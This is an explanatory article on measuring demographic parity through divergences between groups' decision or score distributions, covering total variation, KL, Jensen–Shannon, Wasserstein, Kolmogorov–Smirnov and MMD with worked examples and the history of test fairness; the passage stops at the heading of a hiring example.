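# Measuring demographic parity by the divergence between groups' decision distributions

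## Demographic parity and its measurement by divergence

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as admissions, loans, job interviews and fraud investigations. It holds when the decision is statistically independent of group membership, meaning that every group receives each possible decision at the same rate, whatever its members' qualifications or needs. Few real procedures satisfy it exactly, so people want to know how far a procedure departs from it. A divergence measures this as a single number, which is zero only when the two groups' decision distributions are identical.

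### Groups, decisions and scores

A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, race or age band. Groups must not overlap, but this restricts very little. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the textbook chapter *Classification* that each combination of race and sex, for example, can be treated as a separate group. A decision is the procedure's output, either a yes or no or one of several results. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a given decision.

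In many decision procedures, a model gives each person a score and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Even a crude score can be used this way. For example, a clinic might calculate each patient's body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and flag everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes.

A decision-maker usually wants to know something that is still unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. This is the true outcome, and a group's base rate is the share of its members who have that outcome. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) describe an invented bank with records of 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young ones. In these records, 2,000 experienced workers and 200 young ones repaid their mortgages on time, so the base rates are 33% and 10%.

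For two groups A and B, demographic parity is the following condition, which must hold for every possible decision d:

P(decision = d | group A) = P(decision = d | group B)

The upright bar means "given". When the only decisions are yes and no, the condition reduces to equal selection rates, because groups with equal shares of yes also have equal shares of no. When the decision is a score, the groups must have the same distribution of scores. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, express this as equal selection rates at every threshold. A college whose scores meet this condition can raise or lower its cut-off without losing parity, provided that everyone faces the same cut-off. Equal rates at one threshold don't guarantee this, since the rates may differ at another.

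Parity is more familiar as proportional representation, where each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the pool. In the admissions example in Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page, a college accepts 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants. Both selection rates are 20%, and majority students make up 80% of both the pool and the admitted class. Bargh and colleagues prove that equal selection rates and proportional representation are equivalent. If group A makes up a fraction π of the pool and the two groups' selection rates are a and b, then group A's share of the people selected is πa / (πa + (1 − π)b), which equals π exactly when a = b.

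### The decision distribution and total variation distance

A group's decision distribution lists the share of the group that receives each possible decision. Suppose that a college accepts 50% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. Group A's distribution is 0.50 accept and 0.50 reject, and group B's is 0.40 accept and 0.60 reject. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

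TV(A, B) = ½ × Σ |P(d | A) − P(d | B)|, summed over all decisions d

Here the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The sum is halved because a person missing from one decision is counted under another, so each discrepancy appears twice. For a yes/no decision, the distance equals the gap in selection rates. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when the groups never receive the same decision. At a distance of 0.10, the college would have to change its decision for 10 in every 100 applicants from group B to match the distribution of decisions in group A.

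*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the total variation distance to define degrees of parity. A procedure satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε" when the distance between the groups' decision distributions is at most ε, so the college satisfies it up to bias 0.10. Other divergences weigh the same differences differently, but each is zero exactly when the distributions are identical.

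People often report a ratio instead of a difference. The college's selection-rate ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Two procedures can rank in opposite orders by ratio and by distance. Selection rates of 11% and 1% are 0.10 apart, like the college's, but their ratio is only 0.09. Rates of 5% and 4% have the college's ratio of 0.80 but are only 0.01 apart. Unlike total variation distance, the ratio also depends on which decision one counts. The college's rejection rates, 50% and 60%, have a ratio of 0.83.

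With more than two groups, a common summary is the largest difference and the smallest ratio between any two groups' selection rates. In the course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, Hilde Weerts trains a hiring model on synthetic data and finds selection rates of 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 0.12 and the smallest ratio is 0.48. Neither figure shows which two groups it compares, and Weerts recommends looking at the separate rates as well.

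The formula matters more when there are more than two decisions. Suppose the same college actually has three possible decisions, and the 50% and 40% above were only its outright acceptances.

| Decision | Group A | Group B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Waitlist | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reject | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The differences sum to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30, three times the gap in acceptances. The two-way comparison treated the waitlist as a rejection, which put 30% of group A in the same category as people who had no chance of acceptance. An auditor can therefore shrink the distance by merging categories, and readers should check which outcomes were counted as separate decisions before trusting a small number.

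### What a distance of zero proves

Total variation distance is the largest gap between how often the two groups receive decisions in the same set, across all possible sets of decisions. In the three-way example, the set "accept or waitlist" has the largest gap, 0.30, because it includes 80% of group A and 50% of group B. If the distance is exactly zero, every set of decisions is equally common in both groups. More generally, Dwork and colleagues state that under parity up to bias ε, the gap for any set of outcomes is at most ε.

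A distance of zero also means that the decision gives no information about the group. Suppose an observer knows both distributions, sees one applicant's decision and has to guess the applicant's group. If the groups are equally large, the best strategy is to name the group in which that decision is more common, and this guess is correct with probability (1 + distance) / 2.

The yes/no example shows why. With 100 applicants from each group, the observer answers "A" for every acceptance and is right 50 times, then answers "B" for every rejection and is right 60 times. That makes 110 correct guesses out of 200, or 55%, which is (1 + 0.10) / 2. With three decisions, the observer answers "A" for acceptances and waitlist places and "B" for rejections, and is right 50 + 30 + 50 = 130 times, or 65%. At distance zero the accuracy is 50%, which is chance for groups of equal size. When one group is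 larger, the baseline is the accuracy of always naming that group. In Google's pool of 80 and 20, that strategy is right 80% of the time, and knowing who got in does not improve on it.

The accuracy formula gives an average over all applicants, which can be close to 50% even when a particular decision reveals an applicant's group. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group, and that the college treats the groups alike except that it gives a full scholarship to 10 of the applicants it accepts from group A and to none from group B. The distance is 0.01 and the observer's overall accuracy is 50.5%, yet anyone who holds the scholarship must belong to group A. Dwork and colleagues state that, when the distance is at most ε, the probabilities of belonging to the two groups given any set of outcomes also differ by at most ε. This is correct when the distance is zero and the groups are equally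 large, but it can fail badly when the distance is just above zero. In this example, the probabilities given a scholarship are 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

A third consequence is that later processing that uses only the decision cannot create a gap between groups. The share of a group that ends up with a given result is the share that received each decision, multiplied by the chance that this decision leads to the result, summed over all decisions. Those chances are the same for everybody because the later step uses only the decision. If the groups receive each decision in equal shares, they therefore also reach each result in equal shares, even if the later step involves a lottery. *Classification* makes the same point about scores, where a common threshold preserves independence but thresholds that differ by group may destroy it.

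When the distance is above zero, later processing can shrink it but cannot enlarge it. Suppose that the college admits half of its waitlist by lot. Group A's final admission rate is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 and group B's is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. The final gap of 0.20 is smaller than the distance of 0.30 across all three decisions, but twice the original gap in acceptances. Equalising acceptance rates alone would not have removed the final gap. If both groups had an acceptance rate of 0.45 and kept their waitlist shares of 0.30 and 0.10, the same lottery would produce admission rates of 0.60 and 0.50. The guarantee holds only when the distance covers every possible decision and later processing uses nothing about applicants beyond those decisions, so it no longer applies if someone rereads the applications.

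All of these results concern the true shares. Counts from a sample only estimate them.

### Parity and the true outcome

None of the formulas so far include the true outcome, but other fairness criteria depend on it, mostly through two rates. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who have the outcome, and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who do not. Google's admissions example has figures for both, since it also includes which applicants are qualified.

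| Rate | Selected as a share of | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all applicants | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| True positive rate | qualified applicants | 16 of 35 (46%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| False positive rate | unqualified applicants | 0 of 45 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

"Positive" here means selected, whether or not selection is welcome. In a fraud model, a false positive is an honest person under investigation.

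The distance between the groups in this table is zero, although a qualified majority student has a much better chance than a qualified minority student. An auditor who checks parity uses only the top row and ignores the base rates, which are 44% in the majority and 75% in the minority.

It also follows that perfect predictions can violate parity. If the bank in the mortgage example knew exactly who would repay and selected only those people, it would select 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones, a distance of 0.23. *Group Fairness Metrics* gives the general rule that a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. For classifiers that make mistakes, parity also generally conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. Whether this counts against parity depends on how much one trusts the recorded outcomes, and much of the argument for parity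 starts from doubts about them.

### From test fairness to machine learning

Psychologists who studied tests defined a version of parity about forty years before computer scientists took it up. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the work to the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which employers' and colleges' tests came under public scrutiny. Three definitions that followed all depend on the true outcome. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of succeeding in the job. In the same year Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if it consistently predicted that group's later results too high or too low. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group.

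In a 1971 paper, Richard Darlington rewrote the rival definitions as statements about correlations and added a "starkly simple" one, that the correlation between group membership and test score should be zero. Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise this as a forerunner of demographic parity, though Darlington did not dwell on it. It is weaker than parity because, with two groups, zero correlation means only that the average scores are equal. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group score 20 and half score 80, the averages match, but a threshold of 60 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

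Work on definitions of test fairness stopped soon after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, wrote in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair. Testing continued without a settled definition. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each test-taker by percentile within their own ethnic group, a method that became known as race-norming. Percentiles within a group have the same distribution in every group, so this effectively imposed demographic parity on the scores. Race-norming caused heated controversy, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

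Computer scientists came to the subject through data mining. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) credits a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and co-workers as the first in the field. In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published three ways to make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Their paper received a Test of Time Award in 2020, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

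Calders and Verwer measured discrimination by subtracting the selection rate of the protected group from that of everyone else. For a yes/no decision, the absolute value of this difference is the total variation distance between the groups' decision distributions, and Kamishima and colleagues note that a value of zero implies full independence. One of Calders and Verwer's three methods trains a model with separate parameters for each group, then repeatedly measures the gap in the model's decisions and shifts a little weight between favourable and unfavourable decisions in one group. The algorithm chooses that group to keep the total number of favourable decisions close to the number in the original data, and it stops when the gap has closed.

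Dwork and colleagues followed in 2011 with the definition in terms of total variation distance, which extends to any number of decisions. They were also early critics of parity, arguing that it is insufficient as a general notion of fairness. Their main proposal was a different rule, which requires a procedure to treat similar individuals similarly.

### Reasons for wanting parity

Calders and Verwer had a practical motive. A company that trains a model on past decisions will reproduce any discrimination in them, and the law may punish it for that. If earlier managers unfairly turned women down, a model's accuracy against their decisions partly measures agreement with their prejudice. Parity does not use the recorded decisions as a standard, so the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where flawed or biased measurement has made the recorded outcome untrustworthy.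 This recommendation is sound only if the records are in fact flawed, and the same survey warns that parity misleads when the groups' base rates really do differ.

Agencies often have no record of the truth about people their profiles did not select, because they never investigate them. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, give this as the reason parity is so common in Dutch practice. Investigators used parity to examine checks on whether students were entitled to their grants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights includes it, in the form of proportional representation, in its framework for assessing indirect discrimination when an organisation uses profiles to choose whom to investigate more closely. Bargh and colleagues do not consider parity sufficient, and want organisations to examine base rates before relying on it.

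Another argument for demographic parity is that deleting the group column from the data doesn't work, because other columns can stand in for it. A single visit to a particular website is a very weak hint of a person's gender, but *Classification* explains that a browsing history contains enough such hints to predict gender well. Dwork and colleagues call these stand-ins redundant encodings. Redlining worked similarly in the United States, where lenders once refused whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Kamishima and colleagues cite an online case in which advertisements that mentioned arrest records appeared more often beside first names common among people of African descent, although the delivery system made no deliberate use of race. A test of the inputs would have passed that system, but parity tests the results, so it detects the gap whichever column produced it.

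*Classification* adds that parity is popular among researchers partly because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. The chapter also reports the moral argument that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question and should receive it in proportion to their numbers.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) give the most careful treatment of the moral case for parity in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They separate the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, the measurements an employer sees and the decision itself. Differences between groups with equal potential can arise in two ways. Measurements may misrepresent people's abilities, as when lenders forgive men's late payments more readily than women's, so that equally reliable borrowers end up with different credit histories. Or the groups may develop different abilities, as when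 members of a poorer group take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. In the second case the employer's information is accurate, so the argument for parity has to be that the difference in abilities is unjust.

People disagree about which differences are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality for which people are not responsible. Others see nothing unjust in the advantage children gain when their parents read to them at bedtime, even if this is more common in some cultures than in others. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the injustice of the differences cannot by itself settle whether to impose parity. They give two counterexamples to the rule that, where groups have equal potential, parity should be imposed if and only if biased measurement or unjust circumstances caused the groups to differ.

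## Choosing a divergence: income-prediction models

A badly chosen measure of demographic parity can be near zero while the groups' distributions are far apart. For models that produce scores, researchers often use the gap between the groups' average scores. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used census data to train models that gave men and women almost the same average score, even though the two groups' score distributions were still clearly different.

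### Equal averages with different distributions

Han and colleagues used four public datasets from US government surveys. The oldest, Adult, describes 45,222 people in 1994. The model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its score is the estimated probability that they do. The task is the same for KDD Census, with 284,556 people, and ACS-Income, with 1,664,500. In ACS-Employment, which has 3,236,107 records, the model predicts whether a person has a job.

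On each dataset they trained a four-layer neural network in three ways. Ordinary training rewarded only correct predictions. The second method added a penalty for any gap between the groups' average scores. The third, adversarial training, used another network to predict each person's group from the score, and rewarded the model when those predictions were wrong. They repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data.

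The table gives average results for men and women on two of the datasets. The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The total variation figures are half those in the paper because the paper omits the usual factor of one half.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gap in mean score | Gap in selection rate | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
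|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 85.5% | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.493 |
| Adult, mean-gap penalty | 85.0% | 0.013 | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.403 |
| Adult, adversarial | 76.3% | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.440 |
| ACS-Employment, ordinary | 81.8% | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.211 |
| ACS-Employment, mean-gap penalty | 81.6% | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| ACS-Employment, adversarial | 77.7% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

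On Adult, the penalty removed 95% of the gap in mean scores, but only half of the Wasserstein distance and less than a fifth of the total variation distance. Men's and women's selection rates still differed by almost 16 percentage points. On ACS-Employment, the penalty also brought the selection rates within one percentage point of each other. An auditor who checked only the two usual gaps, in mean scores and selection rates, would have found parity, but the total variation distance was still 0.11.

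The total variation figures are less reliable than the others because Han and colleagues had to estimate smooth curves from the scores before comparing them, which the Wasserstein distance doesn't require. For men and women in ACS-Income, their total variation figure for the ordinary model is 0.074 after halving, but the gap in selection rates is 0.091. The exact total variation distance can't be smaller than that gap, because it is the largest gap between the groups for any set of decisions, so the smoothing must have reduced the measured difference.

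### Two examples to check by hand

Han and colleagues use ten invented people to show how the mean gap fails. In group A, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In group B, all five score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the mean gap is 0. But a threshold of 0.45 selects one person from group A and everyone from group B, and a threshold of 0.6 selects the same person from group A and nobody from group B.

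The paper's other example shows that the selection-rate gap can be zero at one threshold but not at another. Group A has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and group B has 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the gap is 0. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from group A and one of the two people in group B, so the gap is 0.5. The paper gives this second gap as 0.67, which must be a mistake because a group of two can only have a selection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

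Thresholds change in practice. Han and colleagues point out that a college adjusts its cut-off each year because the numbers of applicants and places change.

### Parity at every threshold

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, coined the term strong demographic parity for groups having the same distribution of scores, and so parity at every threshold. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, contrast it with weak demographic parity, which requires only equal average scores. In their motor-insurance data, the average predicted chance of a claim within a year is 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. An insurer could raise every woman's score by about 6% and lower every man's by 3%, making both averages 8.67%. This would achieve weak parity, but the shares of men and women with high premiums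 could still be very different.

Several divergences can measure the departure from strong parity. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists versions that use the Wasserstein, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances. The choice of distance can strongly affect which of two models is measured as closer to parity.

Two of them have a direct meaning in terms of selection rates. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and write a(t) and b(t) for the shares of groups A and B that score above a threshold t. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions, which give the share of each group at or below t:

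KS(A, B) = max over t of |(1 − a(t)) − (1 − b(t))| = max over t of |a(t) − b(t)|

It is therefore the largest selection-rate gap that any threshold can produce. In the ten-person example, this largest gap is 0.8 and occurs at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.5.

The Wasserstein distance comes from pairing the members of the two groups, with fractions of people if the groups differ in size:

W(A, B) = the smallest possible average of |x − y|, where x and y are the scores in each pair

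This equals the selection-rate gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a pair with scores x and y, a threshold gives the two people different decisions only if it lies between their scores, so |x − y| is the share of thresholds that separate them. The average of |x − y| over the pairs therefore equals the share of pairs that a threshold separates, averaged over all thresholds.

That share cannot be smaller than the selection-rate gap. If a threshold selects 80% of group A and 30% of group B, at least 50% of the pairs must contain a selected member of A and a rejected member of B. So no pairing can have an average distance below the average gap. Pairing people by rank, highest with highest and so on down, achieves exactly this minimum. The threshold in the example then separates only the pairs ranked between the top 30% and the top 80%, which make up 50% of the total. Therefore:

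W(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |a(t) − b(t)| dt

In the ten-person example, pairing by rank gives four distances of 0.1 and one of 0.4, which average 0.16. Multiplying the gap at each threshold by the length of the range it covers gives the same total, since the gap is 0.8 over a length of 0.1 and 0.2 over a length of 0.4, and 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. In the four-person example, the distance is 0.1.

The difference in mean scores is the same integral without the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For the ten people, it is −0.08 + 0.08 = 0. In the Adult results, the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.259 under ordinary training, which can happen only if the same group has the higher selection rate at every threshold. With the penalty, the Wasserstein distance is about ten times the mean gap, because the model favours one sex at some thresholds and the other sex at others.

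Jiang and colleagues prove the same equality and add a third interpretation. The Wasserstein distance is the expected share of one group whose decisions would change, at a random threshold, if a developer moved that group's scores as little as possible to match the other group's distribution. They use this to find the common score distribution that changes the fewest decisions across all groups.

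### The average threshold or the worst one

Later researchers have mostly continued to compare whole distributions. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that reduce group differences during training, includes Han and colleagues' Wasserstein measure. *findr* (2026), a credit-risk model, adds a Wasserstein penalty to its training, though according to the paper this does not guarantee a particular gap at every threshold. Researchers disagree mainly about which thresholds should count.

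The Wasserstein distance averages the selection-rate gap over thresholds, so it can hide a serious gap at one of them. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, compared two models on the Adult dataset. The model trained with an earlier method, FairMixup, had a slightly better Wasserstein distance than the model trained with their own method (0.0659 against 0.0724). But its largest gap between the selection rates of men and women was 0.2399, against 0.1362 for their model.

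Jin and colleagues therefore prefer a modified version of the largest gap. In a bank dataset, they found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.118 that came from a large cluster of scores near 0.02. Their measure replaces the gap at each threshold with the smallest gap nearby and takes the largest of these, so a very narrow spike no longer determines the result. The analyst chooses the size of the neighbourhood, and a wider one always gives a smaller or equal value.

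De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, object instead that many thresholds are irrelevant. A company with a limited budget might offer discounts only to the customers most likely to leave, and would never set a threshold low enough to include most of them. Requiring equal distributions among customers who will never receive an offer can make the predictions worse and benefit nobody. They propose to add up the gaps only above the lowest threshold that the company might use:

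W restricted to thresholds above τ = ∫ from τ to 1 of |a(t) − b(t)| dt

For the ten people and a lowest threshold of 0.6, the result is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 instead of 0.16. Part of this fall is unrelated to fairness and occurs because the formula adds up gaps over a shorter range. The average gap over that range is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15, almost the same as the average of 0.16 over the full range. An auditor who uses the restricted version should divide by the length of the range and repeat the check if the company later lowers its threshold.

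### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly a typical decision about a member of group A points to group A rather than group B:

KL(A‖B) = Σ P(d | A) × ln[P(d | A) / P(d | B)], summed over all decisions d

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the college that accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, the acceptances contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.112 and the rejections contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.091, so the divergence is about 0.020 nats. Swapping the groups gives almost the same value here, but the two values can differ enormously in other cases.

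If group A sometimes receives a decision that group B never receives, KL(A‖B) is infinite. This happens in the earlier scholarship example, even though the total variation distance there is only 0.01. KL(B‖A) is 0.010 in that example if the college accepts half of each group. This sensitivity may be useful to someone who wants to detect privileges reserved for one group. It is a nuisance with continuous scores, because hardly any two people have exactly the same score, so group A will almost always have scores that don't appear in group B.

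Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each group with their average distribution M, in which every decision has the share ½P(d | A) + ½P(d | B):

JS(A, B) = ½KL(A‖M) + ½KL(B‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, when the groups have no decision in common. For the college, it is 0.005 nats.

Both belong to a family called f-divergences, which also includes total variation distance. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, give the general definition. When every decision occurs in group B, it reduces to:

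D(A‖B) = Σ P(d | B) × f[P(d | A) / P(d | B)]

The function f must be convex, with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation distance. Developers can use any f-divergence as a training penalty, and *f-FERM* (2023) proves that these divergences either include or bound several common measures of parity violation. Total variation distance has an advantage when there are several groups. According to *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), it is the only f-divergence that satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

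An f-divergence compares the shares of each group that receive the same decision and ignores how far apart different scores are. If everyone in group A scores 0.500 and everyone in group B scores 0.501, the total variation distance is 1, the JS divergence is at its maximum and the KL divergence is infinite. All three take the same values in the ten-person example, because no score occurs in both groups. The Wasserstein distance between 0.500 and 0.501 is 0.001. Ignoring distance is reasonable for decisions with no natural order, such as which of several departments receives an application. Using an f-divergence on scores usually requires sorting them into bands first, and the result depends on the bands. Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it works even when two samples have no scores in common.

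### What counts as near zero

A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.005 can mean a gap of ten percentage points between two groups' selection rates, even though the value looks like parity. The table compares four pairs of selection rates, with the higher-rate group as the first distribution in the KL figures.

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | KL (nats) | JS (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
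| 50% and 45% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 50% and 49% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.00009 |

Halving the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 divides both divergences by about four. For small gaps between selection rates a and b, whose average is m, these approximations hold:

KL ≈ (a − b)² / [2b(1 − b)] and JS ≈ (a − b)² / [8m(1 − m)]

The square appears because the positive and negative terms in the sum almost cancel, as 0.112 and −0.091 did for the college.

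Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence in nats into a limit on the total variation distance:

TV(A, B) ≤ √[KL(A‖B) / 2]

For the college, the limit is √(0.0204 / 2) = 0.101, just above the true distance of 0.10. The KL divergence has to be below 0.001 to guarantee a gap of at most about two percentage points. A small distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence, since in the scholarship example the distance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is infinite.

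The last row of the table might describe a fraud office that investigates 200 of every 100,000 people in one group and 100 of every 100,000 in another. All three divergences are at most 0.001, yet people in the first group are twice as likely to be investigated. When selection is rare, an auditor who cares about relative risk also needs the selection-rate ratio.

Authors also scale the same divergence differently. Vérine and colleagues omit the factors of one half in the Jensen–Shannon formula and report values as high as 1.98, which is possible only with base-2 logarithms. On their scale, the maximum is 2 and the college's divergence is 0.015, three times the figure in nats.

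The Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the distance in the ten-person example is 16 rather than 0.16. If a developer halves every score and threshold, all the decisions stay the same but the distance falls to 0.08. Han and colleagues require that a measure not change when someone rescales the scores. Their total variation measure meets this requirement, but their Wasserstein measure does not. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

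This matters for the adversarial model on Adult. It looks best in their table by Wasserstein distance, at 0.006, but its total variation distance averages 0.44 and varies greatly between runs. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so the model's accuracy of 76% is little better than predicting that everyone does. Yet its average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank high earners above others, is 69%, against 77% for the ordinary model. Most likely, training squeezed the scores into a narrow band, mostly below the threshold, without removing the differences between men and women inside it. A lower threshold could then bring back a large gap in selection rates.

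It also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Han and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. Their evidence is that the mean-gap penalty reduced accuracy only slightly but left the distributions different, while adversarial training brought them closer but reduced accuracy substantially. On Adult, that loss of accuracy may have come from compressing the scores rather than from achieving parity. The ACS-Employment results support the argument better, since adversarial training there reduced the total variation distance to 0.018 and lowered accuracy by four points.

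A fixed cut-off for "near zero" therefore means little without a specified divergence. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which compares income predictions across racial groups, counts a Wasserstein distance below 0.05 as no violation of parity. But at a distance of 0.05, two groups' selection rates can still differ by 50 percentage points across a tenth of all thresholds.

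### More than two groups, and other kinds of output

With more than two groups, a measure of demographic parity has to combine the distances between pairs. Han and colleagues average them, and Jiang and colleagues add them up. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, instead limit the largest. Averaging can greatly understate one group's disadvantage. Suppose nine groups have identical score distributions and a tenth is at a distance of 0.2 from each of them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so the average distance is 0.04, while the largest is 0.2.

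Wang and colleagues also show that the choice of average within a pair of groups matters. When they match people by rank, the ordinary Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average gap in score between matched people. W₂ is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight, and W∞ is the largest gap at any rank. For the ten people, W₁ is 0.16, W₂ is 0.20 and W∞ is 0.40.

For two groups, they derive the predictions that satisfy each limit with the least loss of accuracy, measured by squared error. A limit on W₁ removes small gaps and reduces every larger gap by the same amount. For the ten people, a limit of 0.06 would eliminate the four gaps of 0.1 and leave the top-ranked pair 0.3 apart. A limit on W₂ shrinks all gaps by the same factor, and a limit of 0.10 would halve them. A limit on W∞ reduces only the gaps that exceed it, so a limit of 0.20 would halve the top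 gap and leave the other four unchanged. An insurer that sets prices directly from scores might prefer W∞, since it protects customers at every rank from a large difference.

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess the group from the score and see how well it does. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. Its measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is 0.5. The study of income predictions across racial groups applied this test beside two distances:

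| Pair of groups | AUC | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.709 | 0.338 | 0.256 |
| White and Other | 0.675 | 0.282 | 0.209 |
| Other and Black | 0.628 | 0.216 | 0.143 |

All three measures rank the pairs in the same order. The study labels the Kolmogorov–Smirnov column as p-values, but a p-value would normally fall as two distributions moved apart, so the values are more likely to be distances.

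Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is useful when the output is more complicated than a single score, for example a list of numbers that describes a text or an image. It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two outputs:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

The MMD is zero when members of the same group are no more similar to each other than to members of the other group. With the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, an MMD of zero also guarantees that the distributions are identical. However, the result depends on the kernel's bandwidth, which determines how close two outputs must be to count as similar. For the ten people, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives an MMD of 0.84 and a bandwidth of 1 gives 0.03. Too wide a bandwidth can therefore produce an MMD near zero even when the distributions differ.

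### Which divergence suits which use

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) notes that the right distance may depend on the problem. For most audits, the choice depends on whether the threshold is fixed and whether the size of the difference between two scores is meaningful.

| Measure | Ten-person value | What it ignores | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean scores | 0 | Everything except the average | Comparing average prices or amounts, but not testing for parity |
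| Selection-rate gap at one threshold | 0.8 at 0.45; 0.2 at 0.6 | All other thresholds | A yes/no decision with a fixed threshold, together with the ratio if selection is rare |
| Total variation distance | 1 | How far apart scores are | Several possible decisions with no natural order |
| KL divergence | Infinite | How far apart scores are | Training penalties, and finding decisions that only one group receives |
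| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 nats | How far apart scores are | Symmetric comparisons in which some decisions occur in only one group |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.8 | How many thresholds have a large gap | A score whose users may set any threshold |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.16 | Whether the gap is spread out or concentrated | Scores that set a price or amount, or thresholds that vary widely |
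| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.84 or 0.03, depending on bandwidth | Differences that the kernel smooths away | Outputs with many dimensions |

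## Parity with careless selection: a hiring example

An employer can select carefully from one group and carelessly from another and still produce identical decision distributions for both. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe such a company in *Classification*. No divergence can detect the difference in care, because a divergence depends only on the share of each group that receives each decision, not on which people receive it.

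### Equal hiring rates with unequal care

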